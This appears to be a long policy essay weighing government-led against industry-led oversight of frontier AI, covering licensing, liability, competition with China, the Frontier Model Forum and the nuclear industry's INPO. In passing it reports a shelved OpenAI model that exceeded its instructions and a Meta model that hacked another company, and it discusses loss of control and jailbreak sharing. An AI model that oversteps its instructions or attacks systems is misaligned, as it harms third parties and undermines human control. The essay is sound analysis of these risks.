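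In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts an argument he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. They can end up writing a rule that costs a lot and misses the real danger. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this in its own safety framework, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up nearly all the compliance effort. Anthropic can rewrite its framework in a week, but Congress can't change a law that quickly.

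The best reply is that companies can share information with the government more easily than the government can share it with them. The NSA can't give every engineer at an AI company its files on Russian hackers, but Congress can require companies to report what they know, authorize officials to audit them, and protect employees who speak up, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest.

Officials still have to understand what they receive. If a company reports that its model failed a hacking test, someone at the agency needs to know whether the test was any good. Practitioners surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology largely agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent testing capacity. Anderljung and colleagues call hiring AI experts a priority, but agencies have to compete for them with some of the richest employers in the world. Until the government has that expertise,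 its intelligence is a good reason for it to help with testing and warn companies about threats, but not to replace the companies' own experts.

### The power to compel, punish and retaliate

In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI, along with dozens of life scientists and other experts, asked Congress for screening of sales of synthetic materials that people could use to make biological weapons, according to Fortune (2026). Although an AI company can train its model to refuse to design a virus, it can't make laboratory suppliers check who is buying DNA.

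If four AI developers adopt a safeguard and a fifth doesn't, criminals will use the fifth company's model. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Anderljung and colleagues suggest that officials could enforce such a law by publishing the names of companies that break it, fining them and withdrawing their licenses. They also point out that the Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of public companies. That penalty might deter executives more than a fine, because they can't pass a ban on to shareholders.

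The case for government leadership is even clearer when it comes to retaliating against foreign states. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers will deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI, because each could sabotage the other's projects through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The arrangement may not be stable, but a private company clearly can't make the threat. If Google attacked a Chinese data center, it would commit a crime and might start a war.

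The main worry about this power is that officials will misuse it. One federal judge found that they had done so by labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk, although an appeals court upheld the label under a different law. Nearly a thousand employees of Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

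Amodei, whose company was the target, still wants the government to be able to block models. In the June essay, he proposes limiting that power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Officials would have to consider an outside assessment, and the law would need protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

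These limits would help, but courts are slow. If officials blocked a model for a bad reason, the company might win its case six months later, when the model was already out of date. But refusing to pass an AI law wouldn't remove the danger, because officials pressured Anthropic using laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. A new law would protect companies best if it also restricted the use of those older laws against AI developers, since otherwise it would just give officials another way to pressure them.

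### Why companies can't safely slow down alone

Two AI companies might both prefer to develop AI more slowly. If one slows down and the other doesn't, the cautious company loses customers, researchers and investors, and the dangerous model arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. So neither slows down, though each would accept a rule that bound them both.

Many employees of the leading AI companies describe their own situation this way in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter about the automation of AI research. They see a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and they write that "intense competitive pressure" keeps companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing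 AI development.

One version of the letter lists 1,171 signatories, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories are a small minority of the companies' staff, and people who worry about AI were presumably more likely to sign. But they include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and OpenAI's chief research officer, whose careers depend on building better models quickly. OpenAI also supported the idea as a company, saying in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government".

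The signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible in case it became necessary. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, a regulator or a power to block models. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The letter is good evidence that companies feel trapped by competition, but it isn't an endorsement of any particular law.

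Sacks has told Anthropic and OpenAI that they can slow down by themselves, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he thinks fears of AI harming people are "becoming a panic". Companies have held back models and delayed training, but so far only for weeks or months.

Amodei offers a more hopeful view of competition, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. That could well spread better testing or more openness, which cost relatively little and appeal to researchers, but it's unlikely to persuade a company to give up its place in the market.

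A harder objection is that countries are competing too, and an American law that stops OpenAI from racing Anthropic can't stop countries from racing each other. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium between the great powers would fail, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and neither side could check whether the other had stopped.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that governments may take greater risks than companies. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They suggest that officials who feared losing an AI race might accept a chance of losing control of AI above 10 percent. If so, government leadership could replace a commercial race with a military one.

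Governments can at least negotiate with each other. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't slow anything down, but it could lead to a later agreement, and Anthropic couldn't have arranged one with the Chinese government. The case for a common rule is therefore much stronger within the United States than between countries.

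### Voters can remove officials but not executives

When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf asked who should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but he points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

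The best reason to agree with Karpf is that safety decisions aren't purely technical. Testers might estimate that a model makes a serious attack on hospitals slightly more likely and a new cancer treatment much more likely, but no test can show whether the treatment justifies the added risk. The people who would be in those hospitals have a claim to a say in that decision, and for most of them voting is the only realistic way to have one. Executives, by contrast, answer to boards and shareholders, who have invested in the product.

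In practice voters have limited control over AI policy. Elections come no more than once every two years, and people also vote on the economy, abortion and many other issues. The official who decides whether a model is dangerous is likely to be an appointee whose name few voters know. Elected politicians can also do nothing. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings in September as running into "political intransigence in Washington", and eleven weeks later VandeHei and Allen found that Congress had still passed no new laws.

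A supporter of government leadership can answer that voters can also punish inaction, and that industry leadership is worse because elections don't change who runs OpenAI. This seems right, and it supports giving the public a say in how much risk to accept, but it doesn't show that Congress will use its authority well or in time.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because voters can't punish officials for decisions they don't know about or judge them by rules they haven't seen. Some tests have to stay secret from attackers, but the White House has also withheld its framework for companies. Courts and congressional committees with access to classified material can partly make up for this. Even so, the argument from democracy only supports a government that publishes its rules and explains its decisions as far as it safely can, since officials who do everything in secret are hardly more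 accountable than a company that publishes its safety policy.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture can mean that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, or that large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Sacks raised the second concern when he attacked Amodei's November plan, with its mandatory audits and waiting period. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, according to VandeHei and Allen. He added that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

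The cost of complying with regulation can burden small companies more than large ones. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 20 percent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can increase the power of established companies, and want governments to subsidize compliance for smaller developers.

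Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies. Amodei points to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to the legal site Lawfare. His June proposal would cover only models above a threshold of computing power, and most of the custom models Sacks worries about would presumably fall below it. However, Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions protect them. One reason might be that many build their products on a large company's model and would pay for that company's compliance through higher prices.

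Exemptions also carry safety risks. VandeHei and Allen point out that small models can be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove their guardrails. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would be better than one based on its developer's revenue, but a small company would then have to pay for tests to find out whether it was exempt. The government could run those tests free of charge, which would answer much of Sacks's objection and still catch small models with dangerous capabilities.

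Critics also question Amodei's motives. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that the company's support for regulation draws accusations of regulatory capture. Willison reports that Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on open-weight models, which compete with its products.

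Sacks's charge is better judged by which companies each rule would burden most. It fits mandatory audits fairly well, because they cost a small developer proportionally more. It fits the waiting period badly, because the delay would hurt the leading company most and give its rivals time to catch up, which would be a poor way for Anthropic to protect its lead.

The risk that a regulator will come to serve the industry is harder to dismiss. Anderljung and colleagues think it grows when officials know less than the companies they regulate, as they plainly do in AI. Their remedies include relying on independent experts, consulting a wide range of interest groups, and making former officials wait before taking jobs at companies they regulated. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is wrong to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic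 and OpenAI to design the rules.

The danger of regulatory capture is a reason to be careful about who drafts the law and who works at the agency, but it doesn't support leaving safety to developers. Even a company with too much influence over a regulator would have less control over the rules than one that writes its own. Capture would justify having no regulator only if the captured regulator did more harm, for instance by shutting out a safer competitor, than the companies would do by themselves.

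### From setting standards to blocking models

The five premises don't support the three conclusions equally. The table shows which premises each conclusion depends on most and what else must be true for it to follow.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that sets standards | Outsiders bear most of the harm; only the state may compel | Officials know enough to write useful standards |
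| An agency that can block models | Those two, and officials answer to voters | Tests can identify a dangerous model in time, and penalties afterward would come too late |
| A state-run project | Only the state has the necessary intelligence; companies can't slow down alone | The state would build AI more safely than companies under its supervision, without provoking an attack or abusing its power |

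The case for a standards regulator requires the fewest assumptions. If companies underspend on preventing harm to outsiders, someone has to decide how much is enough, and only the state can enforce that decision. This argument would hold even if the United States had no foreign enemies and only one AI company. Competition strengthens it, since a common standard stops careful companies from losing business to careless ones. The regulator could adopt standards drafted by outside experts, as long as it could enforce them.

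A standard backed by fines already gives companies a motive to comply, so giving an agency the power to block models needs further justification. In the hospital example, a $700 million fine after an attack would have made the better checks worth buying, provided the company expected officials to trace the attack and collect the money. Blocking makes sense if the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for or impossible to reverse, as with a pandemic or an open-weight model that people have already copied. Anderljung and colleagues similarly write that penalties come after a violation, whereas a license can prevent one.

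In 2023 they thought only the most dangerous AI work justified licensing, and that requiring it for the models of the time could be excessive. Amodei has moved in the same direction in response to new evidence. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices, because it wasn't yet clear which rules would help. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough that frontier models should be treated like airplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't let a manufacturer sell a new type of airliner until it has passed technical tests.

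Engineers know how to test an airplane wing, but nobody has a settled method for finding out whether an AI model would try to escape human control. An agency with poor tests would block harmless models and approve dangerous ones, and its approval might make people less careful. So the case for blocking is stronger for hacking and biological weapons, where testers can at least measure what a model can do, than for loss of control.

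Anderljung and colleagues also consider licenses for development, because a company can use an unreleased model or have it stolen. They compare this to the rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before they may fly, and for laboratories that handle certain dangerous germs and toxins, which must register with the federal government and accept inspections. Regulators could make good security a condition of the license before training began, without having to predict what a future model could do.

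### Should the state build the most advanced AI itself?

Some people think regulation isn't enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *Situational Awareness* (*IV. The Project*) that the US government will end up in charge of building superintelligence. He expects the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the ironic quotation marks are his) and Congress to spend trillions on chips. His main reason is espionage. He argues that a startup isn't equipped to run the country's most important defense project, and that without government involvement the country has no hope of resisting an all-out foreign effort to steal its AI secrets.

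The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* proposes a milder approach that would let the government direct AI development without owning it. It notes that the government planned and coordinated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon landings, while private companies did much of the work. Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, likewise relied on private companies to make the vaccines. Nobody coordinates AI development in this way today.

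Aschenbrenner is probably right that AI companies can't keep out a determined foreign intelligence service by themselves. But the government could protect them without taking them over, by setting security standards, screening staff and sharing warnings, much as it does with the private companies that make its fighter jets. The risk of espionage is a reason for close cooperation, but it doesn't by itself show that only government ownership could work.

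A stronger reason for a single project is that merging the companies would end the race between them. But it might also make the race with China more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want the state to have a large role in AI security, reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for this reason. The project they imagine, a secret compound in the desert, would be easy to see by satellite and vulnerable to attack. They argue that China wouldn't wait for the United States to gain permanent superiority and might try to destroy the project first. A race between several American companies could alarm China too, but an official program with the stated aim of dominance would be harder to present as harmless.

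A single project might also produce worse technology. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, warns that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive. If the project's researchers chose a bad approach, no American rival would be left to show them a better one.

The argument from democracy counts against a state-run AI project. Under regulation, the company builds the model and the government judges it, so each has some reason to expose the other's mistakes. In a state-run project, the officials who decided whether a model was safe would work for the same president as those who wanted to use it. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both. A critic in Lawfare adds that secret, militarized development would concentrate power in a few hands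 and make the public more suspicious of AI. The critic compares AI to nuclear power, which lost public trust partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons.

A government with the best AI might also need fewer people to carry out its orders. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains that soldiers and civil servants limit what a president can do, because they have a duty to obey the law and can refuse an unlawful order. An AI system might carry out such an order. This danger exists whenever the government uses AI on a large scale, even if it bought the AI, but a private supplier can at least decline to sell a model for an unlawful purpose.

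However, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether centralizing development would be good or bad overall, and tentatively guesses that it would be bad because of the risk of concentrated power. It recommends working on how to run either one project or several well, instead of trying to bring about a single one. For the United States, that could mean deciding now who would inspect a state-run project and who could shut it down, since there would be little time to decide if the government started one in a crisis.

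## The case for industry-led oversight

Supporters of industry leadership mostly accept that AI can be dangerous. They argue that companies can control the dangers better than the government can, or that government control would create new dangers. "Industry-led" can mean that each company sets its own rules, that companies set common rules, or that the country needs no new rules.

### Three positions with one name

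Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks each company should set its own rules. When the leaders of rival companies called for slower development in September 2026, Zuckerberg (2026) replied that every developer already has "the responsibility and incentive" to work at a safe pace and can do so without waiting for the others. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to improve safety and security. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them. Such a board can restrain a chief executive, though the criteria would still be Meta's own.

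OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was creating a standards body with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

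Self-regulation is a fallback for these companies. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), in July Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted a US-led international forum. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first sought federal oversight for their joint body too, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration.

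The third position is that existing law is enough. Vice President JD Vance came close to it in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Trump's adviser David Sacks would rely on product liability lawsuits. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, has said those companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). OpenAI was also closer to this position in March 2025, when it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership and relief from state AI laws.

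The first and third positions are easy to combine, because without new laws each company sets its own rules anyway. Common rules are harder to combine with either position. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account by 李 of The Information's reporting, says the White House's plan for a public-private regulator stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

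All of these companies and xAI signed September's voluntary White House accord, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Amodei and Zuckerberg could both sign the accord because it has companies promise internal controls and independent audits without settling whether a law should require them.

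### What the Frontier Model Forum does

AI companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit founded in July 2023. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a House subcommittee in June, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI.

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *Progress Update* lists what it covers: flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm. If Google found a prompt that made its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it could send the prompt to OpenAI, which could test its own model the same day. Without the agreement, OpenAI might not learn of the problem until after somebody had used the prompt.

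The Forum says its members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. It has used these to write guidance on how models should answer questions that could help either researchers or attackers, and to build data for testing the models. But it gives no figures for how much members share or how often a warning has prevented harm. The Forum has also allocated more than $10 million for security research and evaluations over nearly three years. That is about $3.5 million a year, which is very little for an industry of this size.

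The Frontier Model Forum can't require much of its members. Its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, describes the sharing as voluntary. A comment on an online discussion site, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone would enforce it. The Forum also develops good practices and advances safety research, but none of its three tasks involves approving or delaying a member's release.

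Reports to the government are voluntary too. According to an issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026), a developer may tell an agency about a new ability or an emerging threat, and what they exchange depends on "mutual agreement" about what is useful to share. A company can therefore withhold embarrassing findings unless another rule requires a report.

Antitrust law limits how companies can cooperate. If several competitors agreed to delay their best products, a court might treat that as collusion even if safety was the reason. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. So even a purely private system would need some government help, at least a promise not to prosecute companies for cooperating.

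The planned Standards Authority would go further than the Forum. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and define how companies should carry out their existing promises. The founders hadn't decided whether it would test models itself, and Stan notes that they hadn't set out its enforcement powers. Open-weight models are the hardest to fix after release, but according to 李, Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably be outside the first round of assessments.

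### The expertise is mostly inside the companies

Supporters of the three positions make many of the same arguments. They say companies know the most about AI, written rules soon go out of date, delay helps China, governments could abuse control over AI, and companies have their own reasons to prevent harm.

An AI developer has the training records and customer usage logs for its models, and it employs many of the people who know how to test them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call such people the scarcest resource and say that expertise has increasingly concentrated in the private sector. Nguyen and Tabassi held senior AI posts in the government, at the NSA and NIST respectively.

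Pay is one reason for the shortage. Most federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year, although agencies have some special authority to pay more. In 2025 Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Few testers get offers that large, but an agency that wants the best people has to compete with companies that make such offers. Some members of the group planning the Standards Authority doubt that CAISI has the resources it would need.

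One objection is that companies know more partly because they control who else gets access. Nguyen and colleagues point out that outsiders now get access at a company's discretion, under a nondisclosure agreement and one release at a time. Outsiders with access have done useful work, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The companies also seek scientific judgment from outside their staff, and the possible scientific advisers for their new body include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

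Supporters can reply that a small agency will still depend on the developer to explain an unfamiliar model, and that testers who don't understand the model may miss the danger or raise a false alarm. This is a good reason to let companies run many of the tests and to ask them how a new rule would work, but it isn't a reason to let them decide whether the results are good enough. Zuckerberg himself says that outside evaluators help Meta do better work.

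Industry funding could also solve part of the staffing problem without giving companies control. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that industry pay most of a standards body's costs so that the body can attract world-class researchers. Congress could make the payment a compulsory fee so that companies couldn't threaten to withdraw it after a bad result.

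### Written rules go out of date

AI tests don't stay useful for long. Researchers published CyBench, a set of hacking exercises for AI agents, in August 2024, and Anthropic's Mythos had completed every exercise by April 2026. A regulator that had adopted CyBench as its test for dangerous hacking skills would now learn little from it, since two models with perfect scores could differ greatly in what they can do to a real network.

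Writing a federal rule can take almost as long as such a test remains useful. President Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers was in effect for almost 15 months, and the Commerce Department never finished the detailed rule. If the rule had named a test, that test could have been nearly obsolete before any company had to take it.

Progress is partly predictable, however. Meserole recalls that in early 2025 researchers forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from roughly 60 to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of that year, and Mythos reached 93 percent. Lawmakers can use such forecasts to write rules for models that don't exist yet. Forecasts of test scores are less useful for unfamiliar dangers, because no one can design a test for a danger that no one has thought of.

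The better answer to this premise is that rules don't have to specify tests. A duty to report a serious incident within 15 days, like California's, doesn't become obsolete when models improve. A law can also require a technical body to keep the tests current. Hassabis suggests updating them every quarter at first, dropping those that models have mastered, and eventually using secret tests so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

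Companies can revise their own rules faster than Congress can revise laws, but they can relax them just as quickly, as Anthropic's changes to its safety policy show. This speed is a good argument for flexible standards that companies help to write, but a weak one for letting companies assess their own compliance.

### How much of the lead over China a review would cost

Many opponents of regulation worry that a delay will let China catch up. Trump gave this reason for postponing his AI order in May 2026. In his August Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg warns against restricting AI's capabilities, especially if other countries impose fewer restrictions.

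American AI models probably lead Chinese ones by a matter of months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A 30-day review would use up about a seventh of the average lead, and the 90 days in the May draft of Trump's order about three-sevenths.

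These fractions make a review before release look more harmful than it would be. If every American model came out a month late, the lead in products on sale would shrink from seven months to six, but it wouldn't keep shrinking with each new model, because researchers could keep working during the review. The military could also use a finished model before the public could.

A delay in development itself would shrink the US lead over China more than testing before release would. If China didn't slow down at all, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a mandatory 60-day wait between models would use up more than half of a seven-month lead. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against rules that slow research than against testing before release.

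Delaying a public release by a month might well slow Chinese developers too, at least a little, because some of them distill American models and can't do so until they have access. The size of the effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which is uncertain.

Companies' behavior suggests that they can tolerate a month's delay. Meta held Muse back for several months, far longer than the 30 days in Trump's order. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners for about two weeks at the government's request, and it remains a leading developer. A company might reply that it can choose the least harmful time for a voluntary delay, whereas a regulator's timetable applies even when a rival is about to launch. That is a fair reason to set firm deadlines for regulators.

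Zuckerberg's essay also proposes a way to avoid most of the delay. Developers would share checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, so that officials could start checking for security problems before the model was finished. Officials would still need a shorter review of the final version, because early results could be misleading if the model's abilities rose sharply late in training. If this worked, even a compulsory review would shorten the American lead only slightly, which weakens the argument that the country must choose between testing and staying ahead.

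### The fear of a government that controls AI

In his essay, Zuckerberg names "government tyranny and surveillance" among the risks of AI. He mainly argues that no single person or institution should control superintelligence. If one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, that person could break into almost any system, but he says that if everyone had one, defenders would use it to make all systems more secure. Meta sells AI to consumers, so spreading AI as widely as possible suits its business, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

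The Department of War's treatment of Anthropic is some evidence for the fear, as is the NSA's role as both a judge and a user of frontier models. An agency that learns about a model while testing it may find uses for it unrelated to safety.

The idea that equal access to AI favors defenders is plausible for well-staffed software companies, but much less so for small operators in water, energy, health care and local government, which Meserole warns have weak defenses. A rural hospital might have the same AI model as its attackers but nobody to install the fixes it recommends. Biological threats are harder still to defend against, because a software patch can't protect people from a new virus.

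The essay also supports government access to AI. It says that those who keep "bad actors in check" should have more power and resources than their opponents, and that some will have more advanced models. Its checkpoint proposal would give officials models for "use and review", so the government could be using an AI system before the public had heard of it. That would help defense but also create some of the concentration of power that Zuckerberg fears.

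Leaving oversight to industry also does not prevent officials from abusing AI. A government can buy a model from a willing supplier, and it can pressure an unwilling one with laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, as it did with Anthropic. It would help to ban particular uses by law, with courts to enforce the ban, and to separate the officials who test models from those who want to use them. Supporters of industry leadership can reasonably say that such protections have failed before. But companies also hold enormous amounts of personal data, and voters have no direct control over how companies use it.

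### Customers, reputation and the limits of liability

Zuckerberg argued in a September post that companies would build AI carefully even if nobody regulated them. He said people won't want AI agents that ignore their instructions, so a developer that neglects alignment will lose customers. Developers also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) describes the post as an apparent break with the heads of other leading AI companies.

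Customers punish some failures. A business won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its files, and OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to shelve a model that exceeded its instructions. But a criminal who asks a model to break into a hospital also wants it to follow instructions. Competition for customers therefore rewards companies for building obedient models, which helps prevent accidents but not misuse. Even with accidents, it doesn't reliably prevent them. According to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), a Meta model had hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published his essay.

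Reputation has similar limits as a check on companies. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) accuses Zuckerberg of spending the 2010s stoking political extremism and addicting teenagers to social media with little thought for the consequences. If the accusation is even partly right, Meta became one of the world's richest companies despite the harm it caused and years of bad publicity. Customers can easily overlook harm to third parties when they like the product.

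Liability is the most promising of these incentives because it makes a company pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. It works best when a harm is moderate in size, easy to trace and clearly the developer's fault, but AI threats to national security often meet none of these conditions. The table compares two hypothetical risks for a company worth $300 billion and assumes, in liability's favor, that victims always win in court.

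| | Hospital shutdown | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance this year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harm if it happens | $1 billion | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm to society | $100 million | $100 million |
| Most the company could pay | $1 billion | $300 billion |
| Expected cost to the company | $100 million | $3 million |

Both risks cost society the same on average, but liability would give the company a reason to spend up to $100 million removing the first and only $3 million removing the second.

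The executives would be exposed to the pandemic themselves, and many of them care about more than money, so they have some further reason to be careful. But these motives are hard to rely on, because each executive would bear only a tiny part of the harm, while their company would collect all the revenue from releasing the model.

Victims don't always win, either. They usually have to show that the developer was careless or that its product was defective, and courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. When a criminal or a foreign spy commits the attack, the developer can argue that the attacker caused the harm. In many states, a business that lost only money in a cyberattack would struggle to sue a developer it had no contract with. If victims had an even chance of winning, both figures in the table's last row would halve.

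Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters. An insurer that might have to pay $5 billion would check companies' safeguards and charge careless ones more. But no private insurer could cover $10 trillion in damages.

Courts could also impose extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse, as the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed. Suppose the carelessness behind the pandemic risk also had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a minor laboratory accident. To make up for the missing $97 million of expected cost, a court would have to charge the company $97 billion for that accident. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual loss, so the accident would have to cause over $10 billion of harm to justify such a sum. Congress could change some of these rules, but needing new law contradicts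 the third position.

Existing liability therefore makes it reasonable to leave many commercial risks to companies. But for catastrophic attacks, the penalty is too small and comes too late for the victims.

### Which premises support a company veto

A company with a veto over uses could refuse to let a customer, including the military, use its model for a particular purpose. Consultation would give companies much less power, since officials would have to hear their advice but could reject it.

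The fear of government abuse is the only premise that directly supports a veto. If officials want to use AI against their political opponents, a company that can only advise them offers no protection, so somebody outside the government has to be able to refuse. But a single company's refusal protects people only if other suppliers refuse too, and the Department of War had alternatives to Claude.

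Developers' expertise supports giving them a narrower veto. A developer that knows its model often misidentifies targets has good grounds for refusing to let it control a weapon. But officials could make the same decision if the company had to show them its test results, so a duty to disclose and consult would achieve most of the same purpose. Rules also go out of date quickly, which is a reason to ask companies to help revise them but not to let them choose which uses to allow.

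Competition with China is a reason not to let AI companies veto military uses of their models. If an American company refuses to supply the armed forces, the military may have to use a worse model, while Chinese companies have far less freedom to refuse their own government. Someone who thinks the American lead in AI matters most should want light regulation of model releases and little power for companies to refuse the military.

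Liability offers some support for industry-led oversight, because a company that has to pay for the consequences of a use should be able to refuse it. This argument applies more to private customers than to the military. A 1988 Supreme Court decision protects military contractors from many lawsuits over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications. A developer may therefore face little liability for military uses, where its refusal would matter most.

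None of this requires industry to lead oversight. A regulator could test a model for hacking and biological dangers and decide whether it was safe to release, and the company could still decline to sell it for mass surveillance.

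## Independent evaluators and supervised self-regulation

Some arrangements divide oversight between the government and private organizations. In supervised self-regulation, the industry checks itself while a public regulator watches and can step in. In a system of licensed evaluators, the government sets a goal and approves outside organizations, and each company hires one of them to judge whether it meets the goal.

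Independent oversight is popular. In Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), 56 percent of respondents trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 50 percent for technology companies and 35 percent for the federal government. Fathom has a stake in this result because it promotes licensed evaluators, but Gallup, which has no such stake, found that 72 percent of its respondents wanted independent experts to test models.

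### How nuclear operators came to police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect its members, and every operator joined.

An INPO team that includes staff from other companies' plants visits each plant about every two years. The team watches how the plant works for around two weeks, then rates it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant, so it relies heavily on embarrassment. Chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private annual meeting. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against every operator.

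The operators' mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant. If the damage is large enough, each operator owes more than $150 million for every reactor it runs.

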